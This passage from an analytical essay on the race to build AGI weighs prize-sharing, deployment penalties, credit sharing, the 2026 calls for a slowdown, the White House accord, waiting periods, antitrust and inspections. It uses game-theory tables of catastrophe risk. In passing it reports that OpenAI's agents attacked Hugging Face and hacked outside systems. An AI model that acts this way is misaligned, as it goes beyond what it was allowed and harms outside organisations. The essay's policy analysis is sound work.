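In the earlier example, π was 80 percent, *I* was 8 and *V* was 30. The loser then has to get 42 percent if *D* is 100 and 49 percent if *D* is 1,000. An even split always works, because a team that goes first loses *I* and gains nothing extra.

With the 42 percent share, a team expects to lose 14 if it deploys first and 10 if it lets its rival go first, so neither wants to go first. Without sharing, a team expected to lose 4 by going first and 20 by letting its rival do so. Sharing also raises how much a safe AGI must be worth before a team would deploy. That threshold rises from 10 to 60, which is enough to cover the deployment cost and both teams' expected losses.

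Tan names the windfall clause as a way to do this, but O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to good causes, not to the losing team as Tan's formula does. The loser must also get its share simply for having lost, because intermediate prizes for making progress would make labs try harder.

The bigger problem is that nobody could force the winner to hand over 42 percent of the prize if, as Tan assumes, it could dominate its rival completely. Labs could settle the division in advance by buying shares in one another, as Google has done with Anthropic, but a winner able to ignore a treaty could also ignore its shareholders. Prize-sharing is therefore most believable in a slow takeoff, when the winner still has to obey the courts and the prizes are already less unequal.

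The formula also needs values for π and *D*, which nobody knows. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, reasoning that waiting too long only postpones the benefits of AGI, while deploying too early could be fatal.

### Charging for the danger

Because of the cancellation effect, the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter a team in Tan's model from going first, but a penalty on only the deploying team would. Tan finds that the penalty should be 2*D*, because each of the two teams loses *D*. When *D* is 100, a penalty of 200 raises the value at which a team deploys from 10 to 60, the same as the 42 percent share does. Harm to people outside the race would justify a larger penalty.

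But nobody can collect a fine after human extinction. Tan would therefore make a lab hand over the money before it deploys an AGI, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, whose buyers' money goes into a separate legal entity. The lab would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This solves the collection problem, but the scheme would then depend on the certifier's ability to judge whether a new kind of system was safe before anyone had used it.

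The amount is also more than labs could pay, as Tan acknowledges. The $80 quadrillion loss from human extinction is more than 50,000 times Anthropic's valuation. The scheme is more realistic for disasters that people would survive, but if a disaster would cost each of two labs $50 billion, the deposit would still be $100 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its record public offering.

A smaller deposit would still help. In the example, a penalty of 80 would deter a team from deploying any AGI worth less than 30. A deposit might also keep out labs that couldn't afford it, and in Gan's model fewer labs means a slower race. But a team that expected to rule the world if it won would probably accept losing its deposit, so Tan wants penalties and prize-sharing together.

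### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

If rivals believed this promise, the leader could slow down near the end without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. OpenAI would also have less to fear from losing, since it would be working on the winning project.

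By late 2026, the race arguably came close to the situation the charter describes. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic was about level with it. If OpenAI thinks it has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, it should probably think the same of Anthropic. Yet OpenAI's quick response to Anthropic's new model in November suggests it was competing as hard as ever.

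OpenAI can do this without clearly breaking its promise, because it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to deserve help. The promise also suits a race with one clear leader better than one in which two labs keep overtaking each other. Keeping it would be much more expensive now than in 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, because investors have since bought shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, expecting the company to compete to the end.

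### Sharing the credit

Rivals can share credit for a discovery more easily than they can share power. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, two large teams with separate detectors searched for the Higgs boson. They announced their results on the same day in July 2012, and physicists credit both with the discovery. Each team's paper had nearly 3,000 authors.

AI labs could make a similar agreement. They could announce in advance that any lab reaching AGI within three months of the first would count as a co-discoverer, so a lead of a few weeks would bring no extra credit. To prove that the second lab hadn't copied the first, labs could deposit dated records of their unreleased models with a neutral party, much as biologists deposit protein structures.

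Sharing credit was easier for the two teams at CERN because they depended on the same accelerator and the same laboratory hosted their announcement. AI labs have no such host, and they would first have to agree on a test for AGI. The public might also remember only one name, whatever the labs agreed. The 2013 Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted it decades earlier, not to the thousands of people who found it. Still, the labs would give up far less by sharing credit than by sharing profits, but sharing credit would slow only people who are racing for fame.

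### The calls to slow down in 2026

Most of the discussion in 2026 was about speed. In July, the 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the speedup they expected from automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case the world needed to buy time, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

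Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge matters if the race is a coordination game. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

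In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, warning of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

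He proposed three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support because some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". Democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He said pacing didn't mean halting technical progress.

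On September 29, Altman, who had backed Amodei's call, said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A private company has less need to impress shareholders every quarter. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was still in the race.

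### The White House accord

On the same day, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack systems in unintended ways
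- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though the signers said "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centers quickly.

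A news report had just cast doubt on self-policing. Basu notes that while Altman was presenting new products, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its committee.

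The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race in his model, because a lab still gains as much from arriving early. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. The table shows what would happen if the audits made every lab devote more of its computing power to safety research.

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research, if labs race | Chance of catastrophe, if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
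|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 54% | 4% |

Multiplying safety research by five would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points if the labs kept racing. The labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't stop them from doing this.

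We can't use Gan's model to judge how well the audits would work. An auditor who caught a lab's agents hacking other companies could prevent a disaster that the model doesn't represent. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find, which makes it harder for rivals to trust one another.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what one of his three labs could achieve by slowing down alone. The last column shows the result if all three kept to the same limit.

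| One lab's computing power for research | Each rival's response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three kept the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In every row, one lab's restraint achieves only 27 to 30 percent of what a common rule would. The rivals slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor. If the prize were worth less than three times a lab's ordinary business, they would instead speed up when one lab slowed down slightly.

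The lab that slows down also pays heavily for it. Let each lab's ordinary business be worth 1 and the prize 3, as in Gan's baseline. His formulas then give these expected rewards:

| | The lab | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only this lab slows to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| All three slow to 0.06% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer but cuts its own chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Most of the benefit goes to its rivals. All three labs would be far better off under a common rule, but a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold in the model, because any lab could gain by speeding up again while the others kept to it.

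In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that restraint can also spread through a "race to the top". He accepts that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real" but thinks a race to the top can counteract it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Gan's model omits this effect because its labs respond only to the prize.

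Embedded evaluators may be an example of a race to the top. Anthropic committed to them in September, and later that month its competitors signed an accord promising outside evaluation. But evaluators needn't slow a lab down much, and it is less clear that rivals would copy a practice that delayed them by months. Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

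### A waiting period

In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit speed. One would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and the other would pace AI development more generally.

For the limit on self-improvement, he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This would slow takeoff, which would also make a short lead less valuable.

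Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time this would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses. His median estimates are uncertain, and those for the waiting periods assume that the rule applies throughout takeoff.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
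|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every lab | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

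By Gan's numbers, the longer waiting period would help, but not enough to make takeoff safe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent when the labs in his model take about 22 months instead of 18. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer. He would also rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities before safety has caught up. That cap is very close to Gan's common rule.

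### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. If three carmakers agreed to delay their new models, customers would have reason to sue, even if the carmakers said the delay was for safety. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns.

American law allows some cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on joint research and standard-setting, which tells officials to weigh a qualifying arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of banning it. He would treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. In his model, labs under a common rule shift computing power from research to customers. Customers get more use of today's AI systems but wait longer for better ones. Because the model doesn't include prices, it can't show whether customers gain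 overall.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks. A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the government would decide the pace instead of the companies.

### Whether the leaders are serving themselves

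Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. An equal slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, because it keeps rivals from overtaking them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the public offering.

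That is a good reason to distrust the leader's choice of rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. Musk also backed Amodei's call, even though his company was months behind and a limit would make it harder to catch up. But he gave up nothing by saying so, and he might have opposed the details of a real law.

Karpf objects more convincingly that a lab could ignore evaluators it had invited in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish a bank. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection. They would require embedded evaluators by law and let the government block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of measuring these risks is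 immature.

### Checking that everyone complies

Even a law limiting the pace would require inspections, since a lab that secretly went faster would improve its odds of building AGI first while its rivals held back. Tan expects inspections to help most while AGI is far off. A lab that can see its rival is far from ready has no need to deploy early and can spend more time on safety.

Tan thinks inspections could backfire near the end of the race. A lab that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out its own, however unsafe, to avoid losing everything. So he wants to combine inspections with prize-sharing, which would give the lab that is behind less to lose by waiting. This is a reason to agree early on how to share the prize, while no lab knows whether it will be giving up a share or asking for one.

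### China and the limits of a domestic slowdown

American labs can't slow down for long by themselves if Chinese labs keep going. Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither possible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States might be enough.

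Lifland disagrees because he thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. Gan's calculations are consistent with this view, since even the best common rule left a 47 percent chance of catastrophe when the delay could last no more than a year.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down. The plan gives up some of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Chinese leaders might also see a pause as a chance to catch up rather than an invitation to negotiate.

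The United States and China have made a small start on cooperation. After a state visit in September, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay. But by October 2, Trump had turned down broader cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
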